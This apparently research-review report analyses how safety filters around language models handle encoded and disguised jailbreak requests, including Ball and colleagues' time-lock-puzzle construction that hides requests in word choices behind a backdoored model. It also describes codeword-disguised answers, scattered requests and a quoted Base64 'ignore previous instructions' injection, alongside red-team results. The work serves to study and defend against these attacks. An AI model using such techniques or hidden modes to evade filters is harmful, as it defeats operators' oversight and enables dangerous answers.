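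Two other estimates cover more kinds of task. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* used 43 benchmarks and measured difficulty by how long a person would typically take. Without written reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on tasks of about three minutes, and the limit for frontier models had roughly doubled each year since 2019. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the newer model's limit is between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

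In the second estimate, Astra was also much better at tasks that need several steps in sequence, such as following a chain of lookups. Decoding a letter-by-letter cipher also takes many small lookups, so the same improvement might help with it. Until someone tests this guess directly, an operator has reason to doubt that a decoded request will always appear in the model's written reasoning.

### What each filter does with text it cannot read

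Maskey and colleagues compared the two approaches by adding filters to GPT-4o and asking it to decode harmless texts and harmful instructions. The table shows the share of texts that GPT-4o decoded exactly. If the share is far lower than without a filter, the filter blocked most of the texts.

| Filter | Caesar, harmless | Caesar, harmful | Morse, harmless | Morse, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
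| None | 90% | 76% | 86% | 86% |
| Perplexity filter on the input | 10% | 6% | 90% | 86% |
| Llama Guard on the input | 88% | 73% | 85% | 87% |
| Llama Guard on the output | 91% | 7% | 87% | 13% |

The perplexity filter blocked most of the Caesar texts whether or not they were harmful, and it let the Morse texts through. Morse code uses only a few symbols, so it may be fairly predictable to a language model, as binary text is. A form filter can flag text that it can't read, but only if the text is unusual by the filter's measure.

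Llama Guard made almost no difference when it checked the enciphered input, but when it checked GPT-4o's decoded output, it blocked most of the harmful texts and few of the harmless ones. It could recognize harmful content well enough for this test, so it had failed on the input mainly because it could not read the cipher. The researchers count some of these blocks as mistakes, because the user had asked the model only to decode a harmful instruction, not to carry it out, but the results still show which filters could detect harmful content.

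A classifier with only two verdicts, "safe" and "unsafe", has to return one of them even for text it can't read. If it has learned to detect dangerous topics or words, it may find none in a cipher and return "safe". A third verdict, "unreadable", would let the operator handle these requests separately. This would add a form check to an intent filter. It would work only if the classifier could detect when it had failed to read a text, and Mistral 7B's tomato sauce recipe suggests that some models can't.

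Blocking every request the filter can't read would also stop harmless ones, such as a student's cryptography exercise. An operator can block fewer harmless requests by flagging only encodings that the target model can read and the filter can't. If the filter can read an encoding, it can judge the request by its aim, and if neither model can read it, a block prevents little harm. With GPT-4o mini screening requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Atbash would have been a strong candidate for flagging.

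### Why an upgrade calls for a new test

A change of target model can make an unchanged filter much less effective. The share of encoded harmful requests that end in a harmful answer depends on three things:

Harmful answers = share the filter passes × share of those the target understands × share of those it answers

The 2023 results show how much the share of requests a model understands can matter. Suppose a filter passed every Base64 request. GPT-3.5 Turbo appeared to understand about 9% of them and answered a third of those, or 3% of the total. GPT-4 appeared to understand all of them and answered 34%. The two models were about equally willing to answer a request they understood, but GPT-4's share of harmful answers was 11 times as high. The figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo is rough because the model appeared to understand only about three requests.

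Better safety training could offset some of this increase by lowering the third number, but an operator can't assume that it will or rely on the filter's old test results to find out. A test in which the old target failed to understand most of the encoded prompts provides very little evidence about the new target.

The operator could start a retest by writing the same harmless passages in many encodings and asking both the new target and the filter to decode them. The filter would need a form flag or further training for any encoding that the target reads much better than the filter does. The operator could then send harmful and harmless requests in those encodings and record all four of Maddula's outcomes. The harmless requests would show whether a failure came from poor reading or from caution, and how many ordinary users the filter would block.

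No list of encodings can be complete, because people can keep inventing new ones, and the target model can help them. When Wei and colleagues had GPT-4 devise ways to disguise text, it came up with leetspeak in Spanish, which it could also understand.

Operators may also need to retest a filter after changing the model's settings. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, letting Opus 4.6 think for longer substantially increased the share of jailbreaks that barely reduced its performance. An operator who raises the thinking limit therefore has the same reason to retest the filter as one who installs a new model.

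## Can a filter decode disguised text before judging it?

A filter can decode disguised text if its developers built in the rule that the disguise follows. Llama Guard blocked most of Maskey and colleagues' enciphered harmful texts once GPT-4o had decoded them, so a filter could do the decoding first. It would use a request's unusual form only to choose how to decode the text, not as a reason to block it, and a classifier would then judge the plain text for intent.

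### Undoing a disguise step by step

A decoding filter could work as follows:

1. Replace look-alike characters. The Cyrillic "а" and the Latin "a" look the same, but a computer stores them as different characters.
2. Remove invisible characters, such as zero-width spaces, which can split a word without leaving a visible gap.
3. Find any passages in a standard encoding and decode them.
4. Repeat these steps until the text stops changing.
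5. Run the classifier on every version of the text and act on the highest score.

Suppose someone asks what "52476c7a6179426d64577873" means. The string is "Disk full" encoded in Base64 and then in hexadecimal, which uses two digits for each character.

| Pass | What the filter finds | Text after the pass |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | What does 52476c7a6179426d64577873 mean? |
| 1 | Hexadecimal | What does RGlzayBmdWxs mean? |
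| 2 | Base64 | What does Disk full mean? |
| 3 | Nothing | No change, so the filter stops |

The classifier then scores the three versions. The filter cleans the characters before decoding because an invisible character inside the string could stop the decoder from recognising it.

The decoder sometimes has to guess which encoding was used. The 24 hexadecimal digits in the example are also valid Base64, but decoding them that way produces bytes that aren't valid text, so the filter can discard the result. Short strings are harder because even an ordinary word like "disk" is valid Base64 and decodes to "v+$". A filter can avoid most such mistakes by ignoring short strings and checking that the output looks like language, such as by counting characters per token.

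Scoring the original prompt as well as each decoded version protects against decoding errors. Changing Cyrillic letters to Latin ones would garble a Russian message, and reversing leetspeak would turn some digits of a serial number into letters. With the original also scored, such errors can't hide a harmful request that was readable to begin with. However, each extra version adds another chance of a false alarm, so an operator should calibrate the threshold on the highest score for each prompt.

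### How much decoding helps

Decoding can greatly improve a filter's ability to catch harmful prompts written in Base64. In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) describe a small local filter that finds Base64, decodes it and adds the label "DECODED" before classifying the prompt. In a test on 100 harmful Base64 prompts, the filter caught 7% without the decoding step and 100% with it. The preprocessing added less than 0.1 milliseconds per request.

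The test shows that the classifier could recognise harmful requests once they were decoded. The test included no harmless Base64, so it doesn't show how often the filter would flag a developer's log file. The published formula for detecting Base64 would also match any four letters in a row, including "disk", so a working version would need a stricter rule.

Decoding did not help the filter catch requests written in readable text and disguised by a research or teaching scenario. At its normal threshold of 0.25, the filter missed all 60 such requests. Ahmed and colleagues report that a threshold of 0.03 caught all 60 without flagging any of 2,000 harmless prompts. That is hard to reconcile with their main results, which imply that the same classifier flagged roughly 100 of those harmless prompts even at the higher threshold of 0.25.

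Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tested the character-cleaning steps on a Polish safety classifier. Their program replaces Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes, closes gaps between spaced-out letters, shortens runs of repeated letters and turns leetspeak back into ordinary letters. It leaves web addresses, email addresses and numbers alone. They applied six disguises to 520 harmful prompts and measured the classifier's F1 score, averaged over five categories of harm.

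| Disguise | F1 without cleaning | F1 with cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6 | |
| Look-alike letters | 47.7 | 49.6 |
| Leetspeak | 41.5 | 47.1 |
| Spaces between letters | 40.9 | 48.5 |
| Repeated letters | 29.6 | 47.6 |
| Polish accents removed | 48.6 | 48.6 |
| Several disguises at once | 34.3 | 42.6 |

On average, the disguises lowered the score by about 9 points, and cleaning the text recovered 6.9 of those points. The program deliberately doesn't restore missing accents, which barely affected the classifier.

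Górski and colleagues call the test a "partly closed loop" because their rules reverse disguises that the researchers applied themselves. The classifier had also seen three of the six disguises in training. An attacker who knew the rules could choose a disguise they don't cover. Since every prompt was harmful, the test can't show whether cleaning causes false alarms on harmless text.

Cleaning recovered about 90% of the loss from repeated letters but only 54% of the loss from several disguises at once, possibly because one disguise can prevent the program from recognising another. These disguises all changed individual characters, and the prompts in the *Reflex-Guard* test used only Base64. Neither result shows how well a filter would handle one encoding inside another, as in the "Disk full" example, and repeated decoding is meant for that case.

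### Paraphrasing the prompt

A filter can also have a language model paraphrase the whole prompt, which requires no list of encodings. Jain and colleagues tried this in 2023 against GCG, an attack that adds a gibberish string to a harmful request. The string has no meaning to preserve, so it usually disappears in the paraphrase. In their tests, the attack then worked about as well as the harmful request alone.

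In one experiment, the target model received a paraphrase instead of the original prompt, and its answers to ordinary instructions got worse. A developer who pastes in a log file, for example, needs the error codes to stay unchanged. An operator could avoid this problem by using the paraphrase only for the safety check and sending the original to the target model.

Paraphrasing doesn't close the capability gap, because the model that rewrites the prompt must be able to read it. If it can't decode a cipher, it may copy the cipher unchanged or make something up. Even an accurate paraphrase can change a guard model's verdict, which depends on wording as well as meaning.

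### Training a guard on disguised text

A guard can also learn to read disguised text directly. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* describes a Russian and English guard whose developers applied eight disguises to both harmful and harmless training examples. Disguising both kinds helps avoid the problem Karne found with indirect wording, where the guard learned to flag the style itself.

The guard still did worse on disguised text. The developers made disguised versions of 450 harmless and 345 harmful Russian prompts.

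| Version | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| Disguised | 13.9% | 12.3% |

The developers tried six rounds of additional training data and one change to the training objective. When the filter caught more disguised harmful prompts, it repeatedly flagged more disguised harmless ones too, and reducing those false alarms made it miss more harmful prompts. All these experiments used a model with 0.6 billion parameters, so a larger one might avoid the trade-off. In the developers' comparison, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, which is about 13 times as large, flagged 5% of the disguised harmless prompts and missed 15% of the harmful ones.

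One of the disguises imitates typing Russian with the keyboard set to English, which turns "привет" ("hi") into "ghbdtn". The guard flagged 26.2% of harmless prompts in this form. People type this way by accident, so the false alarms would affect ordinary users.

Results on the same disguise suggest that the guard had learned specific substitutions rather than a general ability to read disguised text. An earlier version, trained on a keyboard mapping that differed from the test mapping in only a few letters, missed 67.5% of harmful prompts in the test. After the developers matched the mappings and rebalanced the training data, the rate fell to 12.5%. They also made other changes between the two versions, so the mapping may not explain the whole improvement.

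*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from Ant Group's AI Security Lab, describes guards trained on pairs of harmful and harmless examples with similar surface features. In one illustrative pair, the harmful request asks an AI agent to decode and execute a Base64 message that tells it to ignore its previous instructions, while the harmless request asks it to decode and display "Hello World". Another harmless example contains the order number "A7B3D", which teaches the guard that mixed letters and digits aren't necessarily a disguise.

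The readable parts of the Base64 pair also differ, so a guard could learn to flag "execute" and pass "display" without decoding anything. A stricter pair would use the same readable instruction and change only the encoded message. The largest guard scored an F1 of about 97 on the developers' own test of user requests, but that test covers 160 kinds of risk, so the score is weak evidence of how well the guard handles encoded text.

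### Reading, recovering and judging

A filter that decodes a message can still misjudge it. In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used disguised Chinese text to try to separate failures to decode the text from failures to judge it correctly.

Many Chinese characters are made of parts that are also characters. For example, 加 ("add") combines 力 ("strength") and 口 ("mouth"), so someone can disguise it by writing 力口. They can also use the Japanese characters カロ, which look almost the same. A filter can't safely replace every such pair with 加, because the separate characters also appear in ordinary text. People can usually read these disguises without trouble, and two annotators identified the original character 99.1% of the time.

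The researchers took 980 Chinese texts from collections of online hate speech and abuse and labelled each one as hostile, abusive, benign or too unclear to judge. They then disguised the words that mattered most to the label, the words around them, or both. They had twelve recent general-purpose models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, moderate the texts, which were sometimes presented as images. Each of the 176,916 paired tests compared a model's verdict on a disguised text with its verdict on the original.

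When the texts were disguised, the models' miss rate on harmful texts rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the rate at which they flagged benign or unclear texts as harmful rose by 4.7 points. Of the texts they had judged correctly in the original form, the models still judged 75.7% correctly. That share was 81.6% when only the surrounding words were disguised, 77.3% when only the important words were, and 68.3% when both were. Disguising both raised the miss rate on harmful texts by 12.5 points.

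When the texts were disguised, the models lost nearly a quarter of their correct verdicts, which affected about 12% of all the texts. Overall accuracy fell by only 5.0 points, from about 50% to 45%, because wrong verdicts became right on another 7% of the texts. Accuracy on the original texts was low partly because they are hard to label, since the human annotators often disagreed before they settled on final labels.

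To find out where the models went wrong, the researchers asked them for a literal transcription of the text, the message the writer probably intended, a short interpretation and a verdict. They checked the transcription against the disguised text, the recovered message against the original, and the verdict against the correct label. They recorded the first of these three outputs that was wrong.

| First error | Share of disguised texts |
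|---|---|
| Reading the characters | 24.8% |
| Recovering the message | 12.0% |
| Judging the message | 32.8% |
| No error | 30.4% |

The share of reading errors ranged from 16.7% to 33.8%, and the share of judgement errors from 26.5% to 38.9%, depending on how closely a transcription or message had to match.

Better decoding would address the first two kinds of error, but it might not improve the verdicts much. When the models read and recovered the message well enough, they labeled it correctly about 48% of the time, close to their accuracy on the original texts. When they didn't, they were still right about 40% of the time, presumably because enough of the message remained clear. The texts in the two groups may differ in difficulty, so the 8-point difference only roughly estimates what perfect decoding would add.

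Warning the models about disguised text helped slightly. On a balanced subset of 157 texts, the share of correct verdicts that models kept rose by 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points on average, depending on the disguise and whether the model saw text or an image. Some models gained more. When look-alike characters from other scripts disguised the whole text, GPT-5.5 kept 66.7% of its correct verdicts without the warning and 76.8% with it. In a separate test of two models on written text, adding examples of disguised characters to the warning worked less well than the warning alone when the whole text was disguised.

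The choice of model mattered far more than the warning. With no warning and the whole text disguised with look-alike characters, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 91.5% of its correct verdicts, while Intern-S1-Pro, an open model, kept 43.3%. The models judged online comments rather than chatbot requests, so the exact figures may not apply to input filters. Wang and colleagues also warn against treating unusual writing as evidence of harm, since it can also come from dialect, mixed scripts or creative typography.

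### Rules that appear only in the prompt

A decoder can't reverse a rule its developers never gave it, but a user can invent one and explain it to the target model. For example, a message could say that "apple" means "disk" and "pear" means "full", then ask, "Why is my apple pear?" The target model can work out that the question is about a full disk. A decoder finds only ordinary English words, so it leaves the text unchanged.

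Anthropic trained its classifiers to flag any message that sets up a code, but people also define terms and ask for substitutions for ordinary reasons. *SingGuard-NSFA* lists both a harmful request that includes its own replacement rule and a harmless request to change a name throughout a document. To distinguish such requests reliably, a filter has to apply the user's rule and judge the result. That requires a model that can follow the instructions, and the filter has to repeat more of the target model's work as the rule gets more complicated.

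## Can a filter cheaper than the model ever catch every harmful request?

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that no filter that runs much faster than the model can protect every possible model while still letting ordinary requests through. Without that last condition, a filter could catch every harmful request by blocking everything. The theorem applies whether the filter judges form or intent. It doesn't show that any particular chatbot is unsafe, because the proof uses a model designed to defeat fast filters.

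### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem compares two sources of prompts. One is a program that writes harmless prompts and stands in for ordinary users. The other is an attacker's program that turns a harmful request into a prompt. Ball and colleagues show how to build the attacker's program and a matching model so that:

1. The model answers the attacker's prompts as if it had received the harmful requests in plain language.
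2. The model answers harmless prompts normally, with very rare exceptions.
3. No fast filter can distinguish the attacker's prompts from harmless ones much better than by guessing.

If a fast filter can't tell an attacker's prompts from harmless ones, and it flags 1% of the harmless ones, it will flag only about 1% of the attacker's. To catch nearly all the attacks, it would have to block nearly all harmless prompts too.

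The proof needs three main assumptions. The filter must run much faster than the model. Harmless prompts must vary a lot, as they do when millions of people type whatever they like. Finally, time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow for anyone else to solve, must exist.

### A puzzle that takes time to solve

Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced time-lock puzzles in 1996 as a way to send a message that nobody can read until later. Their design uses repeated squaring, keeping only the remainder after each division by a fixed number. For example, start with 2, square it ten times, and keep the remainder after dividing by 77 each time:

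2 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4 → 16

The third squaring gives 16 × 16 = 256, which leaves a remainder of 25. The final answer is 16. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so ten people with calculators can't finish much sooner than one.

The person who sets the puzzle has a shortcut. Squaring 2 ten times raises it to the power of 1,024, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The setter knows that 77 = 7 × 11, and can calculate (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. By Euler's theorem, adding 60 to the exponent doesn't change the remainder in this example. Since 1,024 is 17 × 60 + 4, the setter can replace 2¹⁰²⁴ with 2⁴, which is 16.

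Anyone can factor 77 or notice that the remainders repeat, so a real puzzle uses the product of two very large primes. Nobody knows a practical way to factor such a product with an ordinary computer, or to skip the squarings without knowing the factors. The setter can make the puzzle take far longer to solve while adding very little work to the shortcut.

The answer can serve as the key to a message. Here, the key 16 could mean "move each letter 16 places along the alphabet", which turns "disk" into "tyia". Anyone who completes the ten squarings can reverse the shift. A real puzzle needs stronger encryption, because an attacker could break this cipher by trying all 25 possible shifts.

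An attacker can choose a number of squarings that the model has time to complete and the filter doesn't.

### Hiding the puzzle in ordinary words

A form filter could flag a prompt full of huge numbers, so the attacker's program hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in its choice of words.

When a language model writes, software uses random numbers to pick each word according to the model's probabilities. Suppose the program that writes harmless prompts reaches three points where two words are equally likely: "Hi" or "Hello", "big" or "large", and "file" or "document". Normally, three random bits (zeros or ones) would decide the choices, but the attacker can use three bits of a secret instead. If 0 means the first word and 1 the second, the bits 101 produce "Hello, why does this big document open so slowly?"

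Someone who knows the probabilities can recover the secret bits from the words. But the harmless program could have written the same sentence by chance, and if the bits look random, nothing in the sentence shows where they came from.

Words rarely have equal probabilities. If one word has a probability of 1/4, the program can read two hidden bits and pick that word for 00 and the alternative for 01, 10 or 11. A reader who sees the alternative can't tell which of the three pairs produced it. Ball and colleagues solve this by carrying the unused randomness forward to later words, so that a reader can recover all the hidden bits from a long enough text.

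The whole attack works as follows:

1. The attacker's program creates a puzzle and uses its answer to encrypt a harmful request.
2. It converts the puzzle and the encrypted request into bits that look random to anyone without time to solve the puzzle.
3. It uses those bits to choose the words of an ordinary-looking prompt.
4. The model recovers the bits from the words, does the squarings and decrypts the request.
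5. If the result is on the model's list of harmful requests, the model answers it. Otherwise, it answers the prompt as written.

Harmless prompts also contain recoverable bits, but these almost never decode to anything on the list. Someone who tested the model on ordinary prompts probably wouldn't notice anything wrong.

A fast filter cannot recognise the attacker's prompts, assuming that nobody can quickly distinguish a puzzle from random bits. If it could, anyone could use it to tell the two apart quickly, by turning the bits into a prompt and checking whether the filter flags it.

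A form filter detects nothing unusual in the attacker's prompts because they have almost the same statistics as harmless ones, including perplexity. An intent filter detects only a question about a slow document, because that is what the words mean. An ordinary cipher, unlike this disguise, produces unusual text that a form filter could detect.

The method works only if prompts can vary enough to hold the hidden data. If the product of the two primes has 2,048 bits, a common size in cryptography, the prompt has to hold at least two numbers of about that length. At two bits per word, that would take more than 2,000 words. If a service let users choose only from a menu of eight questions, each choice would hold three bits, far too few to hide a puzzle.

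### A specially built model

*Lecture 18*, notes from an MIT course (Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), explains that the theorem shows only that, for any model, someone can build a modified version that defeats fast filters. It doesn't show that a given deployed model is open to this attack. The modified version is a wrapper around the original, and it needs information about how the harmless prompts are written to recover the hidden bits. There is no obvious reason ordinary training would produce such a wrapper, and Ball and colleagues accept that its behaviour is "contrived".

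They give two reasons to take the result seriously anyway. An outside body, such as a regulator, may want a filter that works for any model without access to its internals, and a single counterexample shows that no fast filter can guarantee this. They also point out that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks. In 2016, a thief took over $60 million by exploiting a flaw in programs on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, that had seemed theoretical.

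The first reason is stronger. The theorem matters most to an operator that puts a filter around a model from a supplier it doesn't trust. The supplier could have added a hidden mode, and an attacker who knew how the mode worked could use it without a secret key. A company that trained its own model has less reason to worry about this attack.

"Much faster" also has a precise meaning. If the puzzle takes t steps, the theorem covers filters that take far fewer than t^ε steps, where ε is an unspecified constant between 0 and 1. If ε were 1/2, a million-step puzzle would defeat filters limited to far fewer than 1,000 steps. A filter with a quarter of the model's time could take 250,000 steps, so the theorem doesn't cover it, though it would probably still run out of time before solving the puzzle.

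These steps happen one after another, so running the filter on more processors wouldn't help. The limit concerns time rather than size, so a small guard model that reasons at length could take more steps than a large model that answers immediately.

No one has proved that squaring has no shortcut, although decades of use in cryptography support the assumption. A large quantum computer could break the puzzle by factoring the product. Other time-lock puzzles may resist quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues left open whether their theorem extends to those puzzles.

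Researchers inspired by the theorem have already used a simple puzzle to get forbidden requests past the filters of several commercial chatbots, according to Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025). The attack didn't need a specially built model, because real models can decode requests that their filters can't.

### Questions that no filter can always answer

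A filter with enough time could solve a time-lock puzzle, but other questions have no general solution, even with unlimited time. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) apply this idea to text that contains or describes a program.

A program could run a second program and delete every file on the disk once the second one finishes. The first program is harmful only if the second finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will finish, so no filter can classify every program of this kind correctly. Rice's theorem extends the result to any property of what programs do, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it.

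Form is much easier to check than intent. A filter can always determine whether a text contains the word "delete", but attackers can rewrite harmful text to pass such a check. A filter could also flag every program that deletes files, but it would then block harmless clean-up scripts. Glukhov and colleagues note that a service could accept only inputs from an approved list, which would reduce the risk but make the model much less useful.

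Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers and prompts, because real computers have limited memory and real prompts have limited length. Most harmful requests are ordinary sentences, and judging them doesn't require predicting what an unknown program will do. Glukhov and colleagues say they haven't proved input filtering impossible. Their impossibility proof for bounded text covers filtering of the model's output when the user may have a secret rule for decoding it.

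They compare filtering to malware detection, where it is also hard in practice to predict what a program will do. They recommend treating harmful use as a security problem, through measures such as access controls and user monitoring, instead of expecting a better classifier to solve it.

### What the NIST proof establishes

A third result is a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. When NIST announced the proof in June 2026, it said the proof showed that no fixed set of safeguards can withstand every possible attack, but the proof establishes a narrower claim.

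*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts a version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Chaitin's version concerns the length of the shortest program that can output a given text. A short program can print the letter "a" a million times, but printing a specific sequence of a million random letters takes a program about as long as the sequence.

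Suppose a checker could confirm, for some prompt, that every program that outputs it is longer than a million bits. Someone could then write a program that searches all prompts and proofs until the checker confirms such a claim, then outputs the prompt. The search program needs some fixed code plus the number one million, which takes only about 20 bits to write. If the whole program were 10,000 bits long, its output would contradict the checker's claim that only programs longer than a million bits can output that prompt. The checker can therefore never confirm such a claim, even though the claim is true of infinitely many prompts.

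Vassilev applies this argument to the prompts that a safety policy blocks. The proof shows that there are true statements about those prompts that no checker can verify. But the statements are about program length, not harm, and the policy already blocks the prompts.

The theorem alone doesn't support the paper's next conclusion, that some harmful prompts will evade any policy. A policy that blocks every prompt also meets the theorem's conditions, and no prompt evades it. The conclusion may well be true of useful filters, but the ambiguity of language and the long record of successful jailbreaks are better evidence for it. Vassilev gives the example of a question about how people break the encryption banks use, which could come from a historian, a student or a thief.

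NIST's advice is sound whether or not the proof supports it. NIST recommends searching constantly for new attacks, updating the safeguards when testers find one, and planning to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have.

### A filter as strong as the model

The theorem about fast filters doesn't rule out a filter that takes as long as the model. Gluch and colleagues give two reasons why this is unattractive. If the filter is as capable as the model and can be trusted, the operator could use it to answer the requests instead. If it can't be trusted, the operator has to make it safe too. Running it on every request could also roughly double the computation.

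A cascade runs the strong filter only on requests that a light classifier flags. This wouldn't help against this attack, because the light classifier can't distinguish the theorem's prompts from ordinary ones. Random checks would work better. Suppose the strong filter can find the hidden requests and examines a random 1% of all prompts. An attacker who sends 300 prompts would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of avoiding every check. The attacker would still get most of the answers, but the operator would probably discover the attack.

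Ball and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker who shares a secret key with the model can hide harmful requests from any filter that runs in a realistic amount of time. This threat is more remote because it requires a model that cooperates secretly with particular users.

A filter could also rewrite each prompt before passing it on. The hidden bits depend on the exact words, so a thorough paraphrase would normally destroy them. The published version of the theorem, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), shows that rewriting fails if the attacker can hide the bits so that they survive the filter's edits. Some watermarks (hidden marks that identify text as a model's work) can survive limited editing, but no known watermark survives every edit. Paraphrasing might therefore stop this attack, although Jain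 and colleagues found that it worsened answers to ordinary requests.

### Looking beyond the prompt

Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to a model's internals, and that government auditors should have it. This access would make a large difference in their construction, because anyone who could read the wrapper's code would find the instructions for recovering bits and solving puzzles.

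A trained model is harder to inspect because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers instead of readable code. But a model that decrypts a request must represent the decrypted request internally in some form, and an activation probe, which reads the model's internal activity, might detect it there. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this would work, because it proves only that fast filters without access to the internals can fail.

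A classifier might still catch the attack by recognising the response as harmful, because the special model answers the hidden request as it would answer a plain one. Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem about output filters, but it concerns answers whose harm is hard to recognise, such as a business plan with harmful long-term effects.

### Letting the filter abstain

A filter can decline to give a verdict instead of labelling every request "safe" or "unsafe". In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) show that, under certain conditions, a classifier with this option makes few mistakes on any set of inputs, even one chosen by an attacker who knows how the classifier works. It also rarely declines inputs like those in its training data.

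The basic idea is to look for more than one rule that fits the training examples. Suppose a classifier has to learn which range of numbers to block. Its examples show that it should block everything from 40 to 60 and pass everything below 20 or above 80. A rule that starts blocking at 25 fits these examples, and so does one that starts at 35. The first rule blocks 30 and the second passes it, so the classifier abstains on 30. Every rule that fits the examples blocks 50, so the classifier can safely block it.

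The guarantee holds only if the correct rule belongs to a known set of fairly simple rules and stays the same after training. The classifier also needs a batch of new inputs before deciding which to decline, because otherwise an attacker who found one mistake could repeat it indefinitely. In a batch, a large cluster of similar inputs can reveal the attack. An operator could review each day's prompts together, but the model would already have answered them.

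An input filter could abstain by sending a request for a slower check. This could help with unfamiliar ciphers, because they differ from the training data. In one of the researchers' experiments, a classifier trained on handwritten lower-case letters then received both lower-case and capital letters. It stayed accurate by declining to classify many of the letters, mostly capitals.

However, the classifier may decline a large share of unusual but harmless inputs. The rate at which it declines new inputs can be as high as its rate for ordinary inputs plus the statistical distance between the two groups, measured from 0 to 1. If it declines 1% of ordinary prompts and the distance is 0.3, it could decline up to 31% of the new ones. A filter trained mainly on English might therefore decline many prompts in Finnish. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that such uneven rejection can be harmful.

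Abstaining doesn't help against the prompts in the filter theorem. No fast filter can reliably tell them from harmless prompts, so it would abstain on both about equally often. The theorem is compatible with the 2020 guarantee because the guarantee requires a classifier that can learn and apply the correct rule. For the special model, applying that rule means solving the puzzle, which takes longer than a fast filter is allowed to run.

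### Why filters still stop most attacks

The filter theorem shows that an undetectable attack exists for some model, whereas a filter's catch rate measures how often it stops the attacks that people try. A filter could stop 98% of those attacks and still be vulnerable to the one in the theorem.

Real attackers also have a harder task than the attacker in the theorem. They have to use the model a company has deployed, which probably has no hidden mode for recovering secret messages from word choices. They can only use disguises the model already understands, and a filter can learn to recognise many of these. This may partly explain why Anthropic's classifier, which also saw the responses, stopped most of the jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tried.

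A high catch rate doesn't guarantee future safety, because attackers can look for cases the filter misses. Anthropic's first prototype withstood thousands of hours of testing, but attackers later got past an improved version. The classifiers had made successful attacks require a lot of effort, as NIST recommends, but had not prevented them entirely.

Whether a filter that misses some harmful requests is good enough depends on how much harm one missed request can do. An operator who mainly wants to prevent spam can tolerate some misses, because each spam message does little damage. A single detailed answer about making a biological weapon could be catastrophic, so an operator worried about that needs safeguards that still work when the input filter fails.

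## Does it help to watch the model's response and internal activity?

Continuing to check after the model begins to answer can catch what an input filter misses. By then the model has decoded the request, so its response and internal activity can reveal a meaning that the filter could not recover from the prompt. Anthropic has used both to make its classifiers harder to get past and to run them with much less compute. There is weaker evidence that these checks work against attackers who know about them and try to evade them.

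### What the response adds

A filter that checks the model's reply doesn't need to be able to decipher the request. To answer an enciphered question about a full disk, the model has to decipher it first, and its reply will usually mention the disk in plain words. This is why Llama Guard caught most of Maskey and colleagues' harmful texts only after GPT-4o had decoded them.

The response can also resolve the ambiguity in a request. A question about how a poison works could lead to a textbook summary or a recipe, and only the recipe is dangerous.

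If a filter waits for the response, the model has to start work on requests that the operator will end up blocking. If the user sees the reply as the model writes it, part of a harmful answer may get through before the check stops the rest. An attacker can also ask the model to disguise its reply.

### Two weaknesses in the earlier system

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers checked the prompt with one classifier and the response with another. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported that further attacks on this design had exposed two weaknesses.

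The first was that attackers could scatter a request through harmless material. In a benign example, someone pastes in a long program in which five functions each return one word of "Why is my disk full?" and asks the model to assemble the question and answer it. The question doesn't appear in the prompt as a sentence.

The second was that attackers could get the model to disguise its answers. If a user tells the model to call the disk an "apple" and old files "seeds", the model might reply, "Remove the seeds from your apple", which looks like cooking advice to a classifier that reads only the reply. In Anthropic's tests, attackers had the model refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings.

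These attacks also made the answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. It scored 32.3% under one attack that combined both techniques and 49% under another, relative drops (or "jailbreak taxes") of about 56% and 34%. Because the drop varied so much, the researchers expected that attackers could find versions that lowered scores less.

### Judging both sides together

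Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It first checks the prompt alone, as an input filter does. It then checks the response together with the prompt, in small batches of tokens as the model writes. The software stores its computations on the earlier text instead of repeating them for each batch.

A classifier that sees both sides of the conversation can connect "Remove the seeds from your apple" to the user's definitions. Scattered requests are also easier to detect, because a model that starts joining the pieces often produces text like the ciphers the classifier has learned to block. The researchers' ordinary input classifier worked well when they gave it the response too, without needing a new training method.

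They compared the designs by red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system. The testers looked for a single technique that would get answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A technique counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions and the answers met at least half as many grading criteria as an unguarded model's answers.

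Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older design. They found two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, less than half the rate. Four of the vulnerabilities in the older design worked on all eight questions, and those took an average of 27 hours to find. One of the two in the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

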